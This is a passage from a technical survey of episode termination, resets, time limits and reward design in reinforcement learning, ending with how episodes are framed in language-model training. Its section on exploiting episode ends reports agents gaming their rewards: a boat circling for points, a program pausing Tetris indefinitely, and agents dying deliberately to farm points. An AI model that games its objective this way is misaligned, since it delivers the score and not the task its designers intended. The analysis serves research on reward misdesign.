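An agent that can see the remaining time can also adjust how much risk it takes. In a driving game, a car is in a queue nine slots from an exit, and reaching the exit gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the run. With one slot and one step left, overtaking is better. With plenty of time left, the car should stay in the queue, because it will almost certainly reach the exit. PPO learned to switch between the two when it could see the remaining time. When it couldn't, it could choose only by position, and it settled on different inferior strategies in different training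 runs.

### A dive at the finish or a million steps

Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps and the remaining time as an input, an agent trained with PPO learned to hop forward efficiently and then dive just before time ran out. The dive gained some extra distance, and the fall that would have followed didn't reduce the total reward because the episode was over.

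The dive is the right behaviour if the task lasts 300 steps, but it would leave a robot that has to keep going lying on the ground. To train for continued hopping, Pardo and colleagues hid the remaining time from the robot and bootstrapped at the time limit. Although its training episodes lasted only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Short episodes were probably enough because hopping is repetitive, so a robot encounters most of the relevant situations within 200 steps. In other tasks, an agent may never reach important states before the limit, and the estimates it bootstraps from will then be unreliable. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states.

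They compared PPO with and without a visible clock on 19 simulated control tasks, most with limits of 1,000 steps. The clock improved performance significantly on several tasks, especially without discounting. Agents without it often performed as well at first but then stopped improving. A robot that keeps falling rarely reaches the time limit, but as it improves, it reaches the limit more often and so receives more of the conflicting targets.

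Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bootstrapping at the time limit with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. Bootstrapping again improved performance substantially, especially for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, both of which reach the limit more readily than the others.

### Termination and truncation

Most researchers use a shared software interface instead of writing their environments from scratch. The most widely used was OpenAI Gym, and its maintained successor is Gymnasium. In older versions of Gym, the environment returned a single signal, "done", when it needed a reset. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programs ignored it.

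Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports how widespread the error was. In July 2022, the maintainers looked at the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. Only one handled time limits correctly. The interface now returns two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and the correct target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,\hat{v}(s')$$

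The faulty programs used "done" where they should have used "terminated". The maintainers rejected several designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without producing an error.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines termination as an end that depends on the state, such as success or failure, and truncation as a cut-off that depends on time.

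Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should drive as fast as it can over exactly that distance, even if the car will crash just beyond the finishing line. If the end is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race will continue. It then earns less reward over the laps that count but approaches the line at a speed it can sustain.

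An episode can end because of the agent's state or because time runs out, and either cause can belong to the task or come from outside it. According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a time limit built into the task counts as a termination, and the agent must then be able to observe the remaining time. A robot that leaves the permitted area may instead trigger a truncation, even though its position caused the cut-off. The update should depend on whether more reward could have followed.

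Bootstrapping at time limits has become common. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) resets its simulated robots after falls and after a set time. The network that estimates values can learn to predict falls but not time-outs, because its inputs don't include the elapsed time, so only time-outs need bootstrapping. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this distinction as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

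Practice still varies. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), a comparison of robot bodies, treats its limit of 1,000 steps as a terminal transition throughout. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, notes that version 3.0 of PufferLib, a library for fast training, still has a single "done" signal and no way to supply an estimated value. Zehnder also warns that training software often stores episodes one after another, so the state recorded after a truncated step is the start of the next episode. Bootstrapping from that state would give the value of starting a new episode instead of the value of continuing the truncated one.

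*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by extending episodes beyond their nominal limit until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, 459 extra steps reduce the missing part of the return to less than 1. Extending episodes works in a simulator but could be expensive on a real machine.

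Some cut-offs carry information about the task even though they come from outside it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a supervisor who presses an emergency stop when a robot behaves badly. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. A stop indicates that something was wrong, but not what the agent should have done instead. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. It landed successfully when Pronovost and colleagues also kept it close to an earlier policy that reflected some knowledge of the task.

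### Training without resets

Correct bootstrapping removes the time limit from the objective, but the robot still goes back to the start every few hundred steps. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) examined what happens when the robot is never sent back.

In one study, researchers adapted five simulated robot tasks so that an agent could always recover from a bad position. For example, they gave the Ant robot's legs a wider range of movement so that it could turn itself over. They then trained four standard algorithms, DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO, for 3 million steps in each of ten runs. In three of the tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs.

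For comparison, they added random resets with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of these three settings increased the final reward per step, measured from the level of an agent that acts at random.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Modified Ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
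| Reaching a target | – | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pushing an object | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

The missing figure is for a case where the agent without resets did worse than random. Choosing the best of three settings makes resets look slightly better than they are, but this cannot explain the largest differences.

Wan and colleagues found two causes. In the standing-up task, a DDPG agent stayed in one poor position for long periods. It could physically leave but did not explore enough to learn how, and a reset moved it elsewhere.

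Swimmer, a snake-like robot, had the opposite problem. Without resets, the recorded angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, in the first million steps. A full turn makes no physical difference, but the drift gave the neural network inputs it had not been trained on. Resets kept the angle close to its starting value.

To test this explanation, Wan and colleagues converted the angles to values within a single turn. The physics did not change and there were no resets, but performance rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. Resets had therefore been compensating for a poor description of the state.

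*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* looks more closely at the first cause, poor exploration. A simulated arm earned a reward of 100 for each target it reached, and the next target appeared only after it had reached the current one. SAC learned the task when the arm was returned to its starting position every 50 steps. Without these resets, it failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs. The arm often stood still or pressed against its joint limit for long periods.

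The cause seems to be how the agent uses its value estimates. The arm kept finding targets by accident when the experimenters replaced the estimates with new random ones at every step, but it found none in the second half of the run when they used one fixed set of random estimates. An agent that follows stable estimates can keep returning to the same few places those estimates lead it to.

Two remedies restored the lost performance in simulation. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the value network. The other remedy makes the agent's actions more random whenever its average reward has not improved over the last 100 steps. On a real robot arm, the added randomness worked, but layer normalisation led to repeated emergency stops. The real-robot results come from a single run per method, so they are weaker evidence than the simulation results.

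Resets can also speed up learning for an agent that would manage without them. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) returned agents to the start at random moments or at fixed intervals. On a large grid, agents reset at a moderate rate learned the shortest path sooner. They reached the goal more often in the same number of steps, and their successful routes were more direct, so knowledge of the goal spread back to the start in fewer episodes. Fixed intervals, which work like a time limit, sped up learning the most, but they did more harm than random resets when they were too short, because they cut off every run that needed longer.

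In a second grid task, the shortest route ran along a cliff, and wind could blow the agent over the edge. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 made a longer, safer route optimal, but the resets did not change the best route. The earlier result that random restarts have the same effect as a discount factor holds only if a restart counts as part of the process whose reward the agent maximises. Here it did not, because Zhou and colleagues' agents did not update their values when a reset occurred.

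Resets help only in tasks where the reward is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Resets helped when the valley was deep and only the exit gave a reward. They made little difference, or did slight harm, when every step carried a penalty that the agent could learn from, and they did not help in a shallower valley.

Together, these experiments are good reason to treat most time-based resets as a training aid. Better state descriptions and better exploration can often replace them without changing what the agent is supposed to achieve.

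### When a reset has a price

Resets after a fall are harder to keep out of the objective because the robot can cause them. In an ordinary episodic task, a robot that falls loses all its later rewards, or about 600 if it earns 6 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. In a continuing task, the reset puts the robot back on its feet and it keeps earning rewards, so the only loss is whatever penalty the designer sets for falling.

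Wan and colleagues compared these two versions of five tasks. They removed the time limits, kept the resets after falls or flips, and subtracted 10 from the reward for each reset. Some agents learned to maximise reward up to the next reset, and others across resets. Both kinds of agent then ran for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. The results for SAC were as follows.

| Robot | Reward per step, trained across resets | Reward per step, trained up to the reset | Resets, trained across resets | Resets, trained up to the reset |
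|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

The humanoid trained across resets fell about once every 60 steps, and the other about once every 7,000. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents trained across resets usually act more aggressively because the extra reward outweighs the occasional penalty. For the humanoid, each additional fall came with about 114 more units of reward. One exception was the Walker2d agent trained across resets with PPO, which fell seven times as often as the other and earned less.

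A second experiment suggests that the trade-off is only part of the explanation. Wan and colleagues trained agents with a reset cost of either 1 or 100 and compared their rewards before subtracting that cost. With the higher cost, SAC's humanoid fell 2.2 times instead of 215, but its reward per step only dropped from 7.64 to 7.61. It fell almost as rarely as the humanoid trained up to the reset, which had earned only 6.16. So most of the earlier difference in reward did not depend on falling. Training across resets seems to have helped the agent learn to walk faster in other ways.

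A high reset cost can even improve learning. For Humanoid with TD3, raising the cost from 1 to 100 increased the reward per step from 6.21 to 7.78 and reduced the number of falls from 275 to 5.5. So even if the true reset cost is 1, training with a cost of 100 produced the better policy. But for Ant with DDPG, the higher cost reduced the reward from 7.13 to 4.60 without reducing the number of resets. Wan and colleagues describe the reset cost as part of both the problem and the solution method, since it expresses how bad a fall is and also affects how well the algorithm learns.

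If a designer removes the end of an episode without setting a suitable penalty, the agent can learn a strange way of moving. In Hopper's original reward function, the robot receives 1 for every step on which it does not fall, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, an agent that maximised reward across resets learned to dive forward, fall, return to its feet and dive again. Diving is faster than hopping, and the agent loses only one point when it falls.

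This agent had a higher average reward per step than the episodic version of SAC in most runs. But it earned less than 1,000 between resets, about what a robot would earn by standing still until the usual time limit. When the experimenters removed the constant reward and subtracted 500 for each fall, the agent learned to hop as well as the episodic one. The original reward function had relied on the end of the episode to discourage falling.

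Other studies differ on how carefully one has to choose the reset penalty. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* found that its results were mostly insensitive to the penalty, although values of 200 and 500 did reduce the humanoid's performance. In *RVI-SAC* (2024), the designer instead limits how often the robot may reset, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to keep resets within that limit. An engineer can probably justify a limit of one fall per thousand steps more easily than a penalty of 100.

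The designer can also let the agent decide when to reset. Wan and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that gets caught in cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock. In their experiments, they removed the automatic resets and added an action that set the probability of a reset. Many agents did about as well as before, and PPO did better with HalfCheetah and Ant. With the humanoid, every algorithm did much worse, and DDPG's final policy earned less reward than random actions did with automatic resets. Without those resets, the agent also has to recognise when it has fallen too badly to recover.

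### Who performs the reset

A simulator can be reset instantly and without effort, but resetting a real robot takes time during which it collects no reward, and a person may need to pick it up or tidy the room. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the episodic setting hides this time and effort, and that algorithms developed with effortless resets can perform poorly without them.

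The paper distinguishes training conditions from conditions of use. A robot may have to practise without resets even though its eventual task comes in episodes. For example, a robot that fits a peg into a hole will normally have a new peg ready each time once it is in use, but during practice someone or something has to take the old peg out.

*Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to undo the work of the first, so that the robot can reset the task itself. In the peg task, the first policy earns a reward when the peg is in the hole, and the second earns more the closer it brings the peg to a fixed position outside. The two policies take turns. The method fails if the first policy does something the robot can't reverse, such as breaking a cup.

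Even researchers working on this problem have rarely removed outside help completely. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews tests of autonomous learning and notes that one established benchmark allows long stretches without intervention but keeps some external resets to the starting conditions. How well its agents would learn without those resets is still an open question.

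## How agents exploit the end of an episode

The Hopper that dived just before its time limit gained reward because nothing after the end of the episode counted, but it couldn't change the limit. In many tasks, the agent's own actions determine when the episode ends, whether by finishing the task, failing or causing a reset. The designer's rewards may then make it worthwhile for the agent to delay the end or hasten it.

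### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward in an episode of $T$ steps. The undiscounted return becomes

$$G_0' = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R_t + c) = G_0 + cT$$

and the expected return of a policy rises by $c$ times the average length of its episodes. If all policies produce episodes of the same length, they all gain the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the length depends on the policy, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. Discounting doesn't remove the effect, because the constant then adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which still depends on $T$.

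For example, a robot is 20 steps from its goal and can crash on its first step, which brings an extra penalty of 10. If it neither reaches the goal nor crashes, the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

| Reward per step | Crash at once | Go to the goal | Stall until the limit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −11 | −20 | −1,000 | Crash |
| −0.1 | −10.1 | −2 | −100 | Go to the goal |
| +1 | −9 | 20 | 1,000 | Stall |

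A bonus for reaching the goal helps only if it exceeds 9 when the reward is −1 per step, or 980 when the reward is +1 per step.

A robot that crashes in the first case has found the policy with the highest return, so the designer chose the wrong rewards. But an agent can also behave badly because it has learned badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest a way to distinguish the two causes. The designer takes a run with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the unwanted version has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole. Knox and colleagues therefore object to the common terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective.

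### Agents that avoid the end

The best-known case of stalling comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race quickly. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

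Circling also scored more than the agent could have earned by completing the course normally, so by the test above, the objective was at fault.

A program from 2013 avoided the end of a game by pausing it. The program played old Nintendo games by searching for sequences of button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory. It had selected those numbers because they went up while a person was playing. In Tetris, it dropped pieces quickly and badly, probably because each one earned a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

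In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames until its search happened to find a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters.

Pausing made sense by the program's own measure, since some of the numbers it tracked, such as the position in the music, probably kept rising while the game was paused. The program stacked pieces poorly in Tetris partly because its search looked only a short way ahead. Its play improved slightly once the screen was nearly full and the end of the game was close enough for the search to reach.

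### Agents that seek the end or a reset

That program also sacrificed lives. In Super Mario Bros., it jumped into a pit that was easy to avoid, apparently because dying set it back by only one screen and its objective did not include the number of lives. In Bubble Bobble, losing a life was a quick way to get back to the starting corner.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a higher-scoring version in the Atari game Road Runner, where a bird collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. Agents learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1. They then have to repeat part of the level, which earns them more points than they would get on Level 2.

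This exploit works only because points after a death still count, so dying acts as a reset in the middle of an episode. If the designer ended the episode at each death, the agent could no longer earn those points.

The trick is partly a failure of learning. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and Saunders and colleagues describe the trick as a local optimum that no human player would get stuck in. An agent that learned to play Level 2 well could presumably score more, so an agent with a better learning algorithm might stop using the trick even if the scoring rules stayed the same.

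The Hopper that learned in 2025 to dive, fall, get up and dive again is a similar case in robotics. But better learning would not have prevented this behavior, because the reward function penalized falling too little.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

A crash in a driving simulator usually ends the episode before the injuries and repairs that would follow a real one. The designer therefore has to penalize the agent for all the harm a crash would cause before the episode ends. To check whether researchers had done this, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail.

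For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of a successful drive, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, though nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than crash it. The table shows two of the seven, followed by one that ranked the outcomes correctly.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Succeed |
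|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 1 km through a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first task, the car earns 1 per metre and a little for gaining speed, and it loses about 2 in penalties when it crashes. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps nearly all the reward it has earned.

A successful drive has the highest return in every row, so an agent that could always drive safely would do so. The flaw affects agents that can't always drive safely, because they still gain by driving.

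Even the two reward functions that rank the outcomes correctly can favour driving over staying parked when the car crashes very often. At the intersection, a successful turn is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, and a crash is worth 9.1 less. Driving is therefore better if the car completes more than about five turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 km. For the other paper's reward function, it is one crash every 1.02 km.

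Knox and colleagues compared these figures with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under the stricter figure, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. This implies that the teenager crashes roughly once per 2,000 km. To require even the teenager's crash rate at the intersection, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

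One of the seven failing reward functions comes from a racing video game, where crashes matter less. There is also a practical argument for small penalties, because an agent that still drives badly may respond to a large one by never moving. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final objective still reflects how bad a crash is.

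Readers would have had trouble checking any of this, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode.

### Survival bias in imitation learning

An agent that learns by imitating an expert doesn't need a hand-written reward function, but it may still learn to stall or quit. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is high when action $a$ in state $s$ looks like the expert's, and the agent receives a reward that increases with $D$.

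Two common formulas for this reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero under both. The first formula therefore rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and the second for ending it, regardless of what the expert did.

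The example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, these steps earn about 0.30 and 0.48, while going back from the second state to the first earns almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing gets 1.06, because it earns the reward for the first step twice.

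A more accurate discriminator would not solve this problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. If that reward is 1 in the three-state example, the expert's route earns 1.99, while moving back and forth forever earns about 50.

Some methods use the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

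The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on the Hopper task with a discriminator that returned 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step. It saw no demonstrations but still reached about a third of the expert's performance. An episode ends when Hopper falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach the agent to stay upright.

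The fix is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. A marker in the state shows whether the episode has ended, so the discriminator can compare the expert's endings with the agent's. If the learned reward is $\rho$ per step after the episode ends, those steps add $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ to the return from the last step, instead of zero. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, they add $99\rho$.

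If the expert finishes quickly and the agent doesn't, the time after the end looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward, so the agent gains by finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible. With the positive formula and no repair, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but with the repair it learned the task quickly from imperfect human demonstrations.

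*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes two drawbacks of the repair. It turns a task with an end into one with an infinite horizon, and the designer has to add the extra states to every environment.

In these cases the agent maximised the reward it was given. The problem came from the convention that the return after an episode ends is zero. That convention is harmless when a designer chooses the other rewards with zero in mind, but a discriminator's reward formula sets them without regard to that zero.

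### Shaping rewards and the final state

When the real reward comes late, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

There is a form of shaping that gives no profit for going in circles. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

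$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, a boat that returns to the same state has gained and lost equal amounts of potential, so the extra rewards for the loop add up to zero. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, showed that shaping of this form preserves the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it unless the designer knows more about the task.

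The end of an episode complicates this result. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$G_0^{\text{shaped}} = G_0 + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ does not change which policy is best, because the agent's actions cannot affect it. But the agent can influence both the final state and the number of steps it takes to get there, so the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ can change the best policy.

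In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent should pick the first, despite its lower reward, for any discount factor above about 0.1.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. The last step then takes back the potential the agent has built up. An earlier proposal was to set only the last shaping reward to zero, but this would not be enough, because the states just before the end could still have misleading potentials.

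Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of this problem. Adding $c$ has the same effect as giving every state, including the last, a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$. For a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that potential is 100. The leftover term for an episode of $N$ steps is $100 \times 0.99^N$, which is largest for the shortest episodes. A continuing task has no last state, so it has no leftover term.

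An agent that sums complete returns should set the shaping potential to zero at a time limit, as Grześ recommends. But an agent that bootstraps there should keep the original potential, because its estimate for the next state already includes the shaping rewards that would have followed.

Recent work still relies on the same condition. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which uses shaping to train robots in precise manipulation, sums over an endless run to prove that its extra reward preserves the best policy, so the final potential disappears. In an episode that ends after a few hundred steps, the proof would also need a final potential of zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned potential is not guaranteed to end at zero, so the designer has to impose this. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does so for rewards that encourage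 exploration, by setting the potential to zero at the episode's last step, whenever that comes.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule by keeping non-zero potentials in final states because they can speed up learning, even though they may change the best policy.

### Death in theoretical agents

The same effect appears in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI predicts what it will observe next, but its probabilities can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting.

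They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids actions that would certainly kill it. If the designer subtracts 1 from these rewards, they fall to between −1 and 0 while the value of death stays at zero, so death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. The designer could prevent this reversal by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

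AIXI itself does not know its environment, and Martin and colleagues show that it becomes too confident of surviving. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe environment or in one with a 10% chance of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of only 11%, because an agent there would survive that long about 12% of the time. The agent can never observe its own death, the one event that would prove the environment dangerous. Unlike the agents in the cases above, which responded correctly to a badly chosen reward, this agent has a wrong belief, even though it reasons correctly from what it has seen.

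Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent whose rewards favored its own death would destroy itself as soon as it could, before it became dangerously intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, because its designers would have to give it a safe way to destroy itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the interpretation of missing probability as death and extends AIXI to a wider class of goals than summed reward.

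### Ending episodes on purpose

Designers of practical systems more often use positive rewards, which give the agent a reason to avoid ending the episode. In one of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined, the episode ends if the car stands still with no obstacle or red light ahead. Good driving earns a positive reward on each step, so a car that stops for no reason loses all the reward it could have earned later.

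*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* develops a gradual version of this idea for limits that an agent should respect on every step, such as the maximum force on a joint. If the agent exceeds its limits by a total of $c$ on some step, the method calculates a continuation probability

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the method is. It then multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by $\alpha$. A violation therefore acts as a partial end of the episode. In one version of the method, the simulated body keeps moving and only its future rewards shrink.

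Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so its return is 100. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a single violation of size 1 would reduce the return to about 82, and a violation of that size on every step would reduce it to about 4.

If the agent instead received −1 per step, a single violation would improve its return from −100 to about −82. The method therefore requires rewards of zero or more. For benchmark tasks with negative rewards, the experimenters added a positive constant during training. The paper proves that this constant adds a bonus proportional to the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen step, so a larger constant makes the agent more careful.

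The main experiments used three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus the effort, so without the limits the best policy would have been not to walk at all. With limits on walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of the feet on the ground, the bodies walked stably after about 5 to 10 million steps.

The experimenters measured how natural the walking was by calculating how much of each stride stayed close to recorded human movement. They compared the method with an existing one that adjusts the penalty for effort during training.

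| Body | Partial endings | Adjusted effort penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The two methods' results are about equal, but with 90 muscles the new method reached its best result after 21 million steps and the older one after 90 million. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

The method discourages violations but does not rule them out, and it is less suited to limits on a total, such as a fuel budget. The paper shows that two policies can have the same survival probability even when one has a far larger total of violations. Once a run has broken its limits badly, almost no future reward is left to lose, so further violations reduce its return very little. In a simulated driving task with a budget for total violations, one version of the method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its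 reward, depending on how strict the experimenters made it.

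## What counts as an episode when language models are trained

A language model can end its own episodes. It writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the episode ends when it produces a stop token. The designer's rewards therefore affect how long its answers are, just as they affect whether a robot finishes its task or stalls.

### One response, one reward

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how researchers usually treat text generation as an MDP.

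| Part of the MDP | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Next state | The same text with the new token at the end |
| Reward | Usually zero until the end, then one score for the whole response |
| Discount factor | Usually 1 |
| Episode | One response, up to the stop token or a maximum length |

The score may come from a program that compares the answer with a known solution, from software tests, or from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The environment has no randomness here, so all the variation between responses comes from the policy.

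Many models also work as agents, which alternate between writing messages and using tools such as a search engine. An episode is then the whole run, from the task description to the last message. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the only reward to the final token of such a run and shows that, with a discount factor of 1, the return is the same whether each token or each complete message counts as a step. With a lower discount factor, the two returns would differ greatly. In a run of ten messages of 500 tokens each, a factor of 0.99 per message leaves about 90% of the final reward, while 0.99 per token leaves almost none.

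Without discounting, all correct runs have the same return, whether the answer takes 500 tokens or 20,000, and whether the model makes no mistakes or makes five and corrects them. Similarly, the robot that receives +1 for escaping from a maze gets the same return however long it takes.

Models trained this way can be very wordy. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used an average of 5,560 tokens per answer on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. They note that ordinary language models could solve many such problems in fewer than 1,000 tokens.

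### Training without a value function

Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value function dominate current practice. The best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO calculates how far each answer's reward $R_i$ is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

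The number $A_i$ is called the advantage. If four of sixteen answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

Every token in a run has the same advantage, so training discourages a good search query in a failed run as strongly as the mistake that caused the failure. Ren and colleagues trained a value network to separate the two. Its estimates changed much more between messages than within them, so their method assigns credit to messages first and then divides it among the tokens. On a web research benchmark, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 48.1% of questions correctly with this method and 39.3% with GRPO. They ran each method only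 once per model size, so chance may account for part of the gap.

The lack of a value function also matters when a response reaches the maximum length. Suppose the software cuts off a model halfway through a calculation that it would have completed correctly 60% of the time. An algorithm with an accurate value function could use its estimate of 0.6 in place of the missing reward, as robotics researchers do when they bootstrap at a time limit. GRPO has no such estimate, and the unfinished text contains no answer to score.

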